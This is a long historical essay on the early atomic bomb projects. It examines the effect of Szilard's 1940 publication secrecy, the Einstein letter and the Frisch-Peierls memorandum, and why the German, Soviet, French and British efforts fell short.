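| How to lay out a reactor of uranium and graphite | Szilard withheld his calculations | Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures until 1943; the Germans first tried a lattice in February 1945 |
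| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | Anderson and Fermi withheld the value | The Germans and the British measured it wrongly; Soviet physicists got it right and published |
| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | Turner withheld his paper | The Germans had the idea in July 1940 and the British in early 1941; Soviet physicists got it from spies in 1943 |
| Uranium-238 turns into neptunium | McMillan and Abelson published | The Germans made neptunium by May 1941 and published in 1942; Soviet physicists made use of the American paper only in 1943 |

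Turner's silence gained very little against Germany, where physicists had the same idea about two months later. Ord thinks countries that could have used McMillan and Abelson's letter did not notice it at the time, so the Germans probably did not get the idea from it, even though it had appeared only weeks earlier.

The layout of a reactor was probably a more valuable secret. In a uniform mixture, neutrons that are slowing down keep hitting uranium-238 at the energies where it captures them most readily. If the uranium is in lumps, more neutrons slow down in the graphite between them and escape capture. Szilard had worked out in July 1939 that a lattice of uranium spheres was the best arrangement. Soviet physicists correctly calculated that a uniform mixture would not run on natural uranium, but wrongly concluded that no reactor would. Once spies told them otherwise, they found the lattice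 almost immediately, which suggests that Szilard's paper could have saved them as much as three years on the wrong design.

### The graphite value

The largest effect claimed for the censorship of 1940 concerns graphite. Later that year the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and got a figure that was much too high. The German programme gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart argues that if Fermi and Anderson had published their own graphite measurement, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

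The mistake was easy to make because boron, a common impurity in graphite, absorbs slow neutrons roughly 200,000 times as readily as carbon does. One boron atom among 200,000 carbon atoms is therefore enough to double the absorption, and an experimenter who does not know about the boron will attribute the extra absorption to the carbon. Ord thinks impurities may explain both the German error and the British one. He also points out that once a group had a wrong value, it had little reason to measure again.

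A published value from Fermi could have given the Germans that reason. But Ord has an awkward fact for Weart's argument: Soviet physicists also worked out that graphite was a good moderator, and published this in 1940 in the *Physical Review*, the journal from which Fermi had withheld his own result. The Germans seem not to have noticed. (Weart writes that Soviet scientists did not at first take carbon seriously. This fits Ord's account well enough, given their mistake about uniform mixtures.)

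A paper by Fermi would have had a better chance of being read, because he was the leading authority on neutrons and German physicists had responded to the French paper of April 1939 within two days. Bothe might well have checked his graphite for impurities if he had known that Fermi disagreed with him. Still, the correct value was in print and didn't help the Germans, so a paper by Fermi would have made a correction more likely but not certain. The Germans would also have needed a great deal of very pure graphite and about 50 tonnes of uranium, compared with one or two tonnes for a heavy-water reactor. The evidence supports little more than Weart's "conceivably".

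Secrecy also hurt the Allies, because it kept the British from learning the result about carbon that Szilard wanted to hide from Germany. Halban and Kowarski escaped to England when France fell, and the British adopted their view that carbon was a poor moderator until the Americans told them otherwise.

### What the silence told Soviet physicists

When a busy field suddenly stops producing papers, people outside it can guess why. Suppose a Soviet physicist thought there was a 10% chance that the Americans were working on a bomb, a 95% chance that they would stop publishing on fission if they were, and a 5% chance that they would stop if they were not. Once he noticed that the papers had stopped, he should raise his estimate that they were working on a bomb to about 68%. These numbers are invented, but Georgy Flerov reasoned in much the same way.

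Flerov, a young physicist, had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. According to the Linda Hall Library, he went through the foreign journals in 1942 and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union needed its own. The Nuclear Museum also dates his letters to Stalin and Kurchatov to 1942.

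Ord dates this realisation to 1940, when the names of prominent physicists began to disappear from the journals. The later date is more convincing for Flerov, because Breit's committee started work only in mid-1940, and a gap of a few months would have meant little. The earlier date may come from a different story. The bookseller Ptak quotes the physicist Herbert York, who was reporting the views of Kurchatov's colleague Igor Golovin. Golovin said the lack of any American response to Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. This account is third-hand, but it would explain why some people were suspicious before 1942.

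Published papers had also worried people. In *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941), Maslov urged the Soviet military to take up atomic energy. He based his case on recent research, most of it published abroad.

Spies probably mattered more than Flerov's letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, write that Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American efforts soon after the German invasion of June 1941, and that this made the Kremlin take greater interest in its nuclear scientists. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the army recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 because intelligence had confirmed Western work on a bomb. The spies' reports gave the government some evidence for what Flerov had suspected, with good reason, from the missing papers.

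American physicists read German silence in the same way. When Szilard tried to reopen the question of secrecy with Joliot in April 1940, he mentioned reports that Germany was blocking publications on uranium and researching it in secret. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided giving itself away. Breit's committee did let harmless papers through, and publishing more of them under well-known names might have made the gap less obvious. But by then most of those physicists were busy with war work and had little to publish.

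### The Philadelphia textbook

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to show that secrecy was futile. They had worked on radar during the war, had no connection with the Manhattan Project, and were not experts on bombs. Their leader, William Stephens, was an assistant professor of physics, and four of the others were graduate students. Each gave seminars on part of the subject, using the prewar literature and the Smyth Report, which the government had released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Early in 1946 they sent a textbook to a publisher.

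The eleventh chapter, on fast-neutron chain reactions, alarmed the officials who read it. It explained how to calculate a critical mass and described setting off a bomb by squeezing its core from all sides with a "spherically symmetrical implosion". This was, in simplified form, how the Nagasaki bomb worked. The Smyth Report had left the method out, and even the word "implosion" was taboo among people who worked on American weapons.

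An official accused the group of seeing secret reports. Stephens answered that "implosion" was in Webster's dictionary, and that their figure for the rate of plutonium production came from remarks by Bohr in the *New York Times*. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, saw that asking for specific cuts would reveal which parts were correct, and recommended that the War Department make no comment. General Groves insisted on removing the section anyway.

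Bradbury's worry was justified. The first version of the Smyth Report included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a fission product builds up, absorbs neutrons and can shut the reactor down. Officials cut the sentence from the next version. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

The Philadelphia group worked out a good deal in a few months, but they had advantages that nobody had in 1939. They knew that a bomb worked, and they knew from the Smyth Report that both uranium-235 and plutonium would do. William Parsons, a naval officer who had helped to develop the bombs, suspected that the group had tried out its guesses on physicists who had been at Los Alamos, though he offered no proof. The group had also not solved the engineering of implosion, which had required a large effort during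 the war. Their book is good evidence that secrecy could not protect the basic ideas for long after Hiroshima, but much weaker evidence about 1939, when physicists would have had to find the same ideas without knowing that any of them led to a bomb.

The book came out in late 1948 without the section on implosion, and hardly anyone noticed it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the United States declassified the idea of implosion in 1951.

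## Did the émigrés' warnings produce the American project?

While Szilard was trying to keep fission research out of the journals, he was also trying to interest a government in it. People credit two warnings from refugee physicists with starting the American bomb project. Szilard drafted the first, which Einstein signed and sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Frisch and Peierls wrote the second for the British government early in 1940, and its conclusions reached Washington the following year. Both warnings passed through several people, and we can ask whether someone else would have done the same in each person's place.

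Einstein's letter is much better known. Time writes of the day he signed it, "Thus the Manhattan Project was born." The Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* says it "led to the Manhattan Project", and the National Archives' page on the *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* repeats the usual view that it launched the project. But the army did not take over the work until the summer of 1942, almost three years after Einstein signed, and very little happened for most of that time.

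### What Einstein asked for

Szilard first wanted to keep the Belgian Congo's uranium away from Germany, and he went to Einstein because Einstein knew the Belgian queen. Then he met Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt's, who suggested warning the president as well.

In the letter, dated 2 August 1939, Einstein wrote that physicists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium soon. He called powerful bombs "conceivable – though much less certain". He thought that one carried by boat and exploded in a port might destroy the port, but that such a bomb could well be too heavy for an aeroplane. GHDI, an online collection of documents on German history, reprints the letter's main passages.

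He then suggested that Roosevelt might like "some permanent contact" with the physicists working on chain reactions in America, and might give the job to someone he trusted. This person would keep government departments informed, look after the supply of uranium ore, and speed up the experiments by getting money from private donors and equipment from industrial laboratories.

Einstein was therefore asking for a go-between, not for a federal bomb project. The Library of Congress reads the passage about donors as a roundabout request for government money. That may be right, but the money would still have been for university research. Einstein ended with a hint about Germany, which had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. He suggested this was because the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, was attached to an institute in Berlin that was repeating some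 of the American work.

### Two years of the Uranium Committee

The outbreak of war kept Sachs from seeing Roosevelt until 11 October. The president was at first noncommittal and worried about finding the money, according to F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), an official Department of Energy history, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning. The letter was only one item in a dossier, according to the National Academies' history. Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. It first met on 21 October, and Szilard, Wigner and Teller attended.

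On 1 November the committee reported that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possible, and recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The Army and Navy provided $6,000 in February 1940. Smyth records that by November only about $3,200 of this had been spent on graphite and cadmium. When the committee met again in April 1940, most of those present wanted to push the work harder, but they put off any definite recommendation until Columbia had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. In June a group of advisers proposed spending about $140,000. Columbia's first real contract, for $40,000, did not start until November.

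Briggs usually gets the blame for the slow progress, but Fermi and Szilard were proposing a reactor, not a bomb. Their "pile", as they called it, would be made of uranium and graphite. It might one day power a ship, but it would be far too big to drop from an aircraft. Gosling quotes Fermi's judgement that in 1939 there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". An official who had to choose between this work and radar had some reason to go slowly.

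In June 1940 Vannevar Bush persuaded Roosevelt to set up the National Defense Research Committee to organise science for the war, and took over the Uranium Committee as part of it. According to Gosling, Bush barred foreign-born scientists from membership, so the people who had started the Uranium Committee no longer sat on it. Breit still consulted Wigner and Teller, and Smyth notes that Fermi and Szilard were still directly in charge of nearly all the work on the chain reaction.

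### Removing the letter

Ruzza, in *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, asks whether anyone in this first chain was indispensable. If Sachs had failed to see the president, Einstein and Szilard would have looked for another courier. They had already written to the aviator Charles Lindbergh, without knowing his politics, and gave up on him after he broadcast an isolationist speech on 15 September. Late that month, with the letter still undelivered, they agreed to give Sachs about ten more days. Ruzza thinks that if Einstein had refused to sign, Szilard would have found another sympathetic scientist, perhaps Fermi.

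Fermi would have been a poor substitute, because he had already tried. In March 1939 George Pegram of Columbia telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Fermi to speak there. Fermi said he was unsure a chain reaction would work, but that if it did, uranium might serve as an explosive. Smyth writes that the Navy only expressed interest and asked to hear more, though Ruzza adds that the meeting brought in some funds. Roosevelt knew of the Navy's lukewarm opinion and told Sachs about it. According to Ruzza, Szilard wanted Einstein because he needed someone at least as famous as Fermi to undo the impression Fermi had left.

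Ruzza concludes that few plausible changes to the events of July to October 1939 would have altered the history of the bomb. This is convincing for the letter's delivery, since Szilard was so persistent that Roosevelt would probably have received a similar warning by the end of the year. But Ruzza's subtitle, *How a Letter Made the Bomb Unavoidable*, assumes that the warning had a large effect once it arrived. Even if nobody had written to Roosevelt, most of what followed could still have happened.

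The Navy already knew about fission. It helped pay the first $6,000, and in the autumn of 1940 it gave the chemist Harold Urey a contract to work on isotope separation. Private foundations paid for most of the American work on separation and chain reactions in 1939 and 1940. Bush set up his research committee because of the war in Europe, not because of uranium. He was president of the Carnegie Institution in Washington, whose physicists had confirmed fission in January 1939, so he would have known about it without Einstein.

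Without the warnings, the clearest loss would have been some graphite. Fermi and Anderson were measuring carbon in the spring of 1940, just when the government's first money became available, and their good result gave Sachs an argument for more support. Without that money, Columbia would have had to find a few thousand dollars elsewhere. Szilard had raised $2,000 for radium on his own the year before, so the search might have delayed the reactor by a few months. The committee may also have done some harm, because it was the obvious place for the British to send their report in 1941, and Briggs filed the report away.

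### What Frisch and Peierls calculated

In Reed's account (*The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, 2025), the Birmingham calculation started from a formula for critical mass that Peierls published in the autumn of 1939. The formula applied to a pure isotope in which fast neutrons carry the chain reaction. Peierls put no numbers into it because nobody had good values for the quantities it needed. Around February 1940, Frisch asked about pure uranium-235, which gave the two men a reason to try putting numbers in.

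With rough guesses for the missing values, the formula gave a critical mass of about 600 grams, a ball slightly smaller than a golf ball. A piece that is only just critical will not explode with much force, so they estimated that a bomb would need a few kilograms.

Their figure was much too low. The modern value is about 46 kilograms, and Reed traces the mistake to the fission cross section, a measure of how large a target a nucleus presents to a neutron. With a larger cross section, a neutron travels a shorter distance before it hits a nucleus, and the radius of the critical sphere shrinks in proportion. Because mass depends on the cube of the radius, cross sections that are four times too large make the critical mass 4³, or 64, times too small. Despite this error, Reed's *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis "fundamentally sound".

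Others revised the estimate several times during the war:

| Who made the estimate | Material | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| Francis Perrin, Paris, May 1939 | Natural uranium oxide | About 40 tonnes |
| Frisch and Peierls, early 1940 | Uranium-235 | About 0.6 kg |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | Uranium-235 | About 10 kg |
| Arthur Compton's committee, November 1941 | Uranium-235 | 2 to 100 kg |
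| Modern value | Uranium-235 | About 46 kg |

Frisch and Peierls were the first to calculate the critical mass of uranium-235, and they concluded from the result that separation on an industrial scale might be worth attempting. Their figure was in pounds and Perrin's earlier one was in tons, but his was for a different material, so they did not reduce his estimate, as people often say they did.

Historians usually say the Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium. Goldberg (1995), in *Big Science*, gives about 200 pounds, or 91 kilograms. That is probably too high, since by Ord's figure each uranium bomb needed about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains only about 70 kilograms of uranium-235.

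The mistake may have helped, because a correct estimate in the spring of 1940 might have seemed like one more reason to leave the subject until after the war. A factory that has to produce 46 kilograms of uranium-235 must do nearly eighty times as much work as one that produces 600 grams. The mistake mattered less by the end of 1941, when the American reviewers allowed for as much as 100 kilograms and still thought a bomb feasible.

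### From Birmingham to the MAUD report

Frisch and Peierls set out their case in a short memorandum in plain language, with a technical appendix. They estimated that a bomb would be as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite and that the blast would "probably cover the center of a big city." They proposed keeping the uranium in two pieces and bringing them together quickly to set it off, much as the Hiroshima bomb later did. They also warned that the radiation would kill many civilians, which might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use.

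Frisch and Peierls gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the head of their department, who sent it to Henry Tizard, the head of the government's scientific committee on air warfare. Tizard asked George Thomson to form a group to look into it. The group became the MAUD Committee, whose members included James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. Frisch and Peierls could not join because they were refugees, but Thomson took them on as consultants.

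By July 1941 the committee had a plan to separate uranium-235 by gaseous diffusion, in which a gaseous uranium compound passes through thousands of porous barriers and the lighter isotope gets through slightly more easily. It estimated that a critical mass of about 10 kilograms would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Two years earlier, Einstein had been able to tell Roosevelt only that a bomb might be possible and might have to be carried by boat, without giving a date or a method of making one.

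These findings reached the Americans by several routes besides the copy sent to Briggs. Bush and James Conant, the Harvard president who now ran the National Defense Research Committee, received a draft from the committee's London office in July. Thomson handed the official report to Conant on 3 October. Urey and Pegram went to England that autumn to see the work.

Oliphant, who flew to the United States in the summer of 1941, was not the only messenger. His visit mattered more for its effect on American physicists than for the news he brought, especially its effect on Ernest Lawrence, a forceful advocate whom Bush had to take seriously.

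In September Lawrence and Conant discussed the bomb with Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, at a celebration there. Conant had been one of the main sceptics. According to the Nuclear Museum, he replied, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first," and added that nothing significant would happen unless they put everything they had into it. Without Oliphant, Bush would still have known the British view, but he might have waited longer for Conant and the American physicists to share it.

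### What Roosevelt approved, and what it cost

On 9 October 1941 Bush met Roosevelt and Vice-President Henry Wallace, summarised the British findings and stressed how uncertain they were. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* explains that Roosevelt approved only research and development, though people often describe this meeting as the decision to build the bomb. Bush could find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but he needed the president's permission before going into production. Roosevelt said he could find the money and told Bush to move as fast as possible.

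Compton's committee confirmed the main British conclusions on 6 November. Bush sent its report to the president on the 27th and went ahead without waiting for a reply. On 18 December, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Conant told the leaders of the reorganised programme that the new policy was an all-out effort. Smyth adds that Conant thought only the military value of a bomb could justify such an effort. Roosevelt did not reply until 19 January 1942, when he returned the report with a short handwritten note that began "V. B. OK".

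In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible in 1944, and Roosevelt answered that time was "very much of the essence." The army took charge in June, but Bush still found the work too slow and asked for a more aggressive officer. General Leslie Groves took command in September, and the project soon had the highest priority for scarce materials. Goldberg writes that by the end of December Groves had committed the project to spending more than half a billion dollars.

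| Date | Money |
|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 from the Army and Navy |
| November 1940 | $40,000 for Columbia |
| By November 1941 | About $300,000 in all, for sixteen projects |
| 18 December 1941 | $400,000 for Lawrence alone |
| Total up to September 1942 | About $15 million |
| September 1942 to August 1945 | About $1.8 billion |

Ord uses the last two figures to compare the programme before and after the United States made a major commitment to it, and the second is about 120 times the first. The other figures suggest an earlier turning point. The sixteen projects approved by November 1941 account for about 2% of the $15 million, so nearly all of that money dates from the ten months after Bush saw Roosevelt. Lawrence's grant in December was larger than all sixteen combined. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars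 by November 1941, more than ten times the total for uranium work.

Gosling concludes that "no single decision created the American atomic bomb project." Roosevelt approved full production on 28 December 1942, but by then he and Bush had committed the country to the project in many small steps. A warning that came a little later might therefore still have had an effect.

### Would Bush have acted without the British?

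The Bodleian Libraries' catalogue of Peierls's papers states, in its entry for *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, 1940, 1978-1995*, that all the histories of the period acknowledge the memorandum's role in the British and American projects. Goldberg's essay is close to an exception, since it follows Bush from one review to the next and hardly mentions the British. Goldberg writes that in April 1941 Bush decided he had to either push ahead with uranium or suspend the work until after the war and move its scientists to something more urgent. Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee of experts, and he did not like its first two answers. The third was that the United States could almost certainly build a bomb within a few years for about $133 million, and Bush used it to justify reorganising the programme.

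Bush had American reasons to ask for a review that spring. Smyth credits the idea to Briggs, who wanted an impartial opinion. Gosling gives more weight to Lawrence, who had been complaining since early 1941 that the Uranium Committee was too slow. Lawrence could point to new results from his laboratory in Berkeley, where Glenn Seaborg had identified plutonium in February and shown by May that it was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to fission. Fermi and Szilard's pile, which had looked like a source of power, now looked like a way to make material for a bomb.

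But before the MAUD report arrived, Bush had asked the country's leading physicists for two reviews, and neither gave him a case for a bomb. Compton's committee reported in May that, with more money, scientists could produce radioactive material to drop on an enemy by 1943 and an engine for ships in three or four years. It expected a bomb eventually, but not before 1945. The only bomb it discussed used slow neutrons, which would not have worked. In July a second group, which also included engineers, endorsed the first report and could promise no immediate applications.

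The MAUD draft reached Bush a few days later. Gosling writes that Bush and Conant "immediately went to work", while Goldberg says Bush let the matter rest for several months. Both may be partly right, since Bush strengthened the Uranium Committee that summer but did not see the president until October.

Smyth argues that the American and British conclusions were independent, because nobody showed the British report to the Academy's committee. The committee's calculations were independent, but the British results influenced what it was asked to calculate. According to Gosling, Bush told Compton to look specifically at the critical mass and destructive power of a bomb, partly to check the British results. Lawrence, who sat on the committee, had also talked to Oliphant. By November its members knew that another group of able physicists believed a bomb was possible, and roughly why.

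Bush might have reached the same point without British help. Smyth mentions two American reasons for the third review besides British optimism. Physicists had made new measurements of how readily uranium-235 fissions, and more of them had come to believe that they could separate it. Gosling writes that physicists also knew by the spring of 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons, but lacked the enriched uranium to test whether these would work. Some Americans must therefore have understood the point, but Compton's committee did not include it in the report it wrote for Bush a year later, and Ord finds that the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb until the British explained it.

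According to Goldberg, the May report had recommended six more months of research before reconsidering whether to continue. Bush would then have returned to the question at about the time of Pearl Harbor. War would have made him more willing to take a risk on the project, but it would also have strengthened the argument that physicists should work on radar and other weapons they could finish in time. With only the first two reports, he could reasonably have decided either way. Wellerstein is probably right to treat the British report as decisive, and Goldberg's account shows that it worked so quickly because Bush already wanted an answer and had just set up an organisation that could act on one.

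### Which warning was harder to replace?

Einstein's letter contained very little that American officials could not have learned elsewhere. The physics was in the journals, Fermi had told the Navy about it, and nearly every refugee physicist in the country feared Germany. Szilard needed Einstein's name to get the president's attention, and the result was a small committee. Einstein later regretted signing the letter, but the bomb would probably have been ready at about the same time without his signature.

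Frisch and Peierls told the British government something it could not have learned from anyone else that spring. The formula they used was in print, and any good theorist could have applied it, but for a year after the discovery of fission nobody is known to have asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. The people who passed their answer along were easier to replace. Tizard could have chosen someone other than Thomson to lead the inquiry, and Bush had a draft of its report before Oliphant arrived.

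The memorandum did less for the plutonium bomb. The MAUD Committee set plutonium aside to concentrate on uranium-235, and the Americans came to plutonium through Fermi and Szilard's pile and the work at Berkeley. But the United States committed large sums to plutonium reactors only after Bush and Roosevelt believed that a bomb could be ready during the war, and the British had done most to convince them. Someone in America would very likely have made the Birmingham calculation eventually, since measurements of uranium-235 were improving. But by July 1941 nobody there had made it convincingly enough to change Bush's mind, and each month he waited would have delayed the first bomb and brought it closer to the end of the war.

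## Would another country have built it?

If Bush had gone on waiting, another country might have built the first bomb. Germany, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Japan had all begun work on fission by 1941, and none of them needed Einstein's letter to Roosevelt to start. But when Japan surrendered in August 1945, none of the five had built a bomb of its own, or even a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The table shows how far each got, with the United States for comparison.

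| Country | What its scientists knew | What it lacked | People | In 1942 | In 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Uranium-235 would explode, and a reactor should make a second explosive | A worked-out bomb design, cyclotrons, enough heavy water | About 100 scientists | Neutrons multiplied in a small test reactor; the army gave up the project | No working reactor |
| Britain | How a uranium-235 bomb would work, and roughly how much it needed | Spare industry, sites safe from bombers | About 30 scientists at Los Alamos at most; others in Britain and Canada | A plan for a separation plant, but no plant | Junior partner in the American project |
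| France | How a reactor might work; a bomb design that would have failed | Time before the German invasion | A core team of three | Under occupation, with two of the three in exile | Liberated, with no bomb programme |
| Soviet Union | A uranium-235 bomb needs fast neutrons; nothing about plutonium until 1943 | Uranium, heavy water, the right reactor layout | About 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943 | No research until the autumn | American designs from spies, but no reactor |
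| Japan | A bomb was possible in principle | Uranium, coordination | About 100 researchers | Feasibility studies | Still at the research stage |
| United States | All of the above | Nothing essential | About 125,000 workers at the peak | First reactor in December | Three bombs exploded by 9 August |

The headcounts are only roughly comparable. Ord gives the Soviet, Japanese and American figures, and the Soviet one dates from just after the programme restarted. Many of the German scientists worked on fission only part of the time. Popp and colleagues note that German journals printed some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, several by leading members of the uranium project.

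### Germany and the decision of 1942

Germany started early. The Ministry of Education gathered a group of physicists in April 1939, and the army took over the work when war began in September. Many physicists had already been called up, but according to the historian Serhii Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the army released them to work on fission. One of them, Erich Bagge, recalled that when somebody at a meeting that September asked whether they ought to do such a thing, Walther Bothe stood up and answered, "Gentlemen, it must be done."

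Kurt Diebner, who ran the army's nuclear office, took charge of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. Its Dutch director, Peter Debye, had left for America rather than become a German citizen. The army then divided the work among institutes in Berlin, Leipzig, Hamburg, Heidelberg and elsewhere, which often competed for the same uranium and heavy water.

The best German result came from Leipzig. Heisenberg and Robert Döpel surrounded a neutron source with alternating layers of uranium and heavy water, and by about May 1942 they were detecting more neutrons than the source supplied. Fission was therefore producing neutrons faster than the materials absorbed them, so a large enough version of the device would have run without the source. The Leipzig device itself depended on the source, so Plokhy goes too far in calling the result a chain reaction.

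Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago got a similar result a month or two later with a much larger experiment. The Leipzig experiment used 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water, while Fermi's used 32 tonnes of graphite. By December Fermi had 350 tonnes of graphite and more than 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide, enough for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Germany produced less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal in the whole war. Its last experiment, in the spring of 1945, contained 1.4 tonnes of heavy water, less than a quarter of what the Americans put into their first heavy-water reactor.

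Bothe's graphite measurement probably wasn't what held Germany back. Walker found that Army Ordnance knew about the impurities in his graphite and chose heavy water because purer graphite looked too expensive. If Walker is right, a published American measurement would probably have changed little.

By the time of the Leipzig result, the army had decided against a bomb. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, an order went out to stop research that would not produce results in time to be useful. Army Ordnance turned down the industrial programme that Diebner's group had urged, and passed the project to civilian research bodies. Walker shows that Army Ordnance made this decision alone, more than half a year before the June 1942 meeting with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, to which Heisenberg later attributed it. Heisenberg had been prominent at that meeting. Popp and colleagues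 date the army's long report on the project to February 1942, so the decision probably can't be dated more exactly than the winter of 1941–42.

The Americans were committing themselves at just this time. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of Walker's latest book, points out that the two programmes went in opposite directions in these months. Officials on both sides expected a bomb to take years. The Germans concluded that it would come too late for the war, while the Americans thought it might decide a long war.

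Germany could still pay for an enormous weapons programme. Speer backed the V-2 rocket after becoming convinced that a bomb was hopeless, and it cost about two billion marks, some 200 times the budget of the uranium project. At 2.5 marks to the dollar, that is $800 million, less than half the cost of the Manhattan Project, contrary to Ord's claim that the V-2 cost more. But Germany had a smaller economy, and Popp and colleagues judge the burden to have been about the same.

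### Would not or could not

Two opposite explanations for the German failure became popular after the war. Samuel Goudsmit, chief scientist of the American Alsos mission that searched Europe for German bomb work, blamed incompetence. He claimed that the Germans had mistaken a runaway reactor for a bomb and had never seriously considered plutonium. Walker found both claims false, and Goudsmit later admitted that some of his details were wrong. The other explanation was that the physicists had held back for moral reasons. The journalist Thomas Powers took this furthest in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Heisenberg deliberately withheld information from officials and colleagues to prevent a German bomb.

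Peierls rejected Powers's theory in The New York Review of Books, largely because of what Heisenberg said at Farm Hall. When Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, he thought the announcement was a bluff. He told Otto Hahn that he had never worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, because he had never believed anyone could get it pure. He then estimated about a ton. He knew that a large explosion takes about eighty generations of fission, and wrongly assumed that the uranium had to be big enough to hold a neutron through a correspondingly large number of collisions. A neutron only has to stay inside long enough, on average, to produce one more neutron. A week later he gave his colleagues a correct method and a figure of 16 kilograms.

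Heisenberg would hardly have got the answer so wrong in a private conversation if he had secretly known it for years. He could have been putting on an act for British listeners, but the transcripts make that unlikely. When Diebner wondered aloud whether the house contained microphones, Heisenberg laughed and said the British were not "as cute as all that".

Heisenberg's bad arithmetic in the transcripts cannot be the whole explanation, because German Army Ordnance had a usable figure. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who edited the transcripts for The New York Review of Books, notes that Army Ordnance was working with an estimate of about 100 kilograms. This was the upper end of the range that Compton's committee gave Bush in November 1941, and Bush went ahead, while officials in Berlin decided against it.

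Heisenberg gave a more ordinary reason at Farm Hall. He said the physicists would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men, meaning the nerve to stake so much on an uncertain project. He also said that he had been glad, at the bottom of his heart, to be working on a reactor and not a bomb. Peierls found this believable, but thought no one could know what they would have done if a wartime bomb had looked practical.

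Historians still disagree about how hard the German physicists tried to build a bomb. Walker thinks they did as much as they could with the materials they had, although their government never attempted the industrial effort a bomb required. Popp and colleagues answer that the physicists did not try at all. They found no German work on fast neutrons in uranium-235, and although the introduction to the army's February 1942 report praised plutonium, the technical chapters described no work on it. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as trying. On either account, the army turned down a larger programme, so the physicists did not have to sabotage anything.

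Powers thought Germany could have succeeded if the army had said yes, because German work began in 1939 and the Manhattan Project only in 1942. Peierls replied that this leaves out the laboratory studies in Britain and America, which started at most six months after the German ones. Popp and colleagues rule out a German uranium bomb. The American separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used nearly 1% of the electricity in the United States, which generated about three times as much as Germany. German plants of that size would also have been an easy target for bombers.

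They think Germany could just conceivably have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had begun a determined programme by about the middle of 1940. Even then, the Germans would have lacked a cyclotron, a particle accelerator that was the only means of making enough plutonium to study before anyone had a reactor. In the middle of 1940, Germany had also just defeated France and saw no need for a new weapon. When the war turned against it and it might have wanted one, too little time remained.

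### France and Britain

In May 1939, Joliot's group in Paris applied for a patent on an explosive charge made from uranium. Popp and colleagues find several sound ideas in it, such as keeping the uranium in pieces too small to explode on their own and bringing them together to detonate it. But the group did not mention separating uranium-235 and planned to slow the neutrons down, so their bomb would not have worked.

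The French physicists were better placed to build a reactor. Weart says in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that they offered a share in their patents to the Belgian company that owned the Congo's uranium. Raoul Dautry, a senior official with good military connections, helped them buy Norway's stock of heavy water before Germany could get it. After German forces broke through in 1940, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski took the heavy water to Bordeaux and from there to England. Several wagonloads of uranium spent the war on a French railway siding. Joliot stayed in Paris, where he kept his laboratory open under German supervision and became a leader of the Resistance. Because France lost the war before the question arose, we can learn almost nothing from its failure about whether a French government would have paid for a bomb.

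Britain had the best early science because Frisch and Peierls had asked the right question, and the MAUD Committee had turned their answer into a plan by the summer of 1941. But the committee badly underestimated the cost. According to Ord, it estimated that a plant that could make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants for uranium-235 cost at least $870 million and produced fewer bombs. The committee also expected running costs of $1.4 million per bomb, but the Americans spent about $97 million.

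Some of that difference was due to American haste, since the United States built several kinds of separation plant at once, while the British planned to use only gaseous diffusion. But the American diffusion plant alone cost nearly $500 million, about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's budget and more than twenty times the British estimate.

Labour would have been as hard to find as money. The American project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, or about one for every 1,100 people in the country. The same workforce would have been about one in every 380 people in Britain, which was already fully mobilised and needed its engineers for aircraft, ships and radar. Any large plant would also have been within range of German bombers. The British moved Halban and Kowarski's reactor work to Canada partly because it was safer there.

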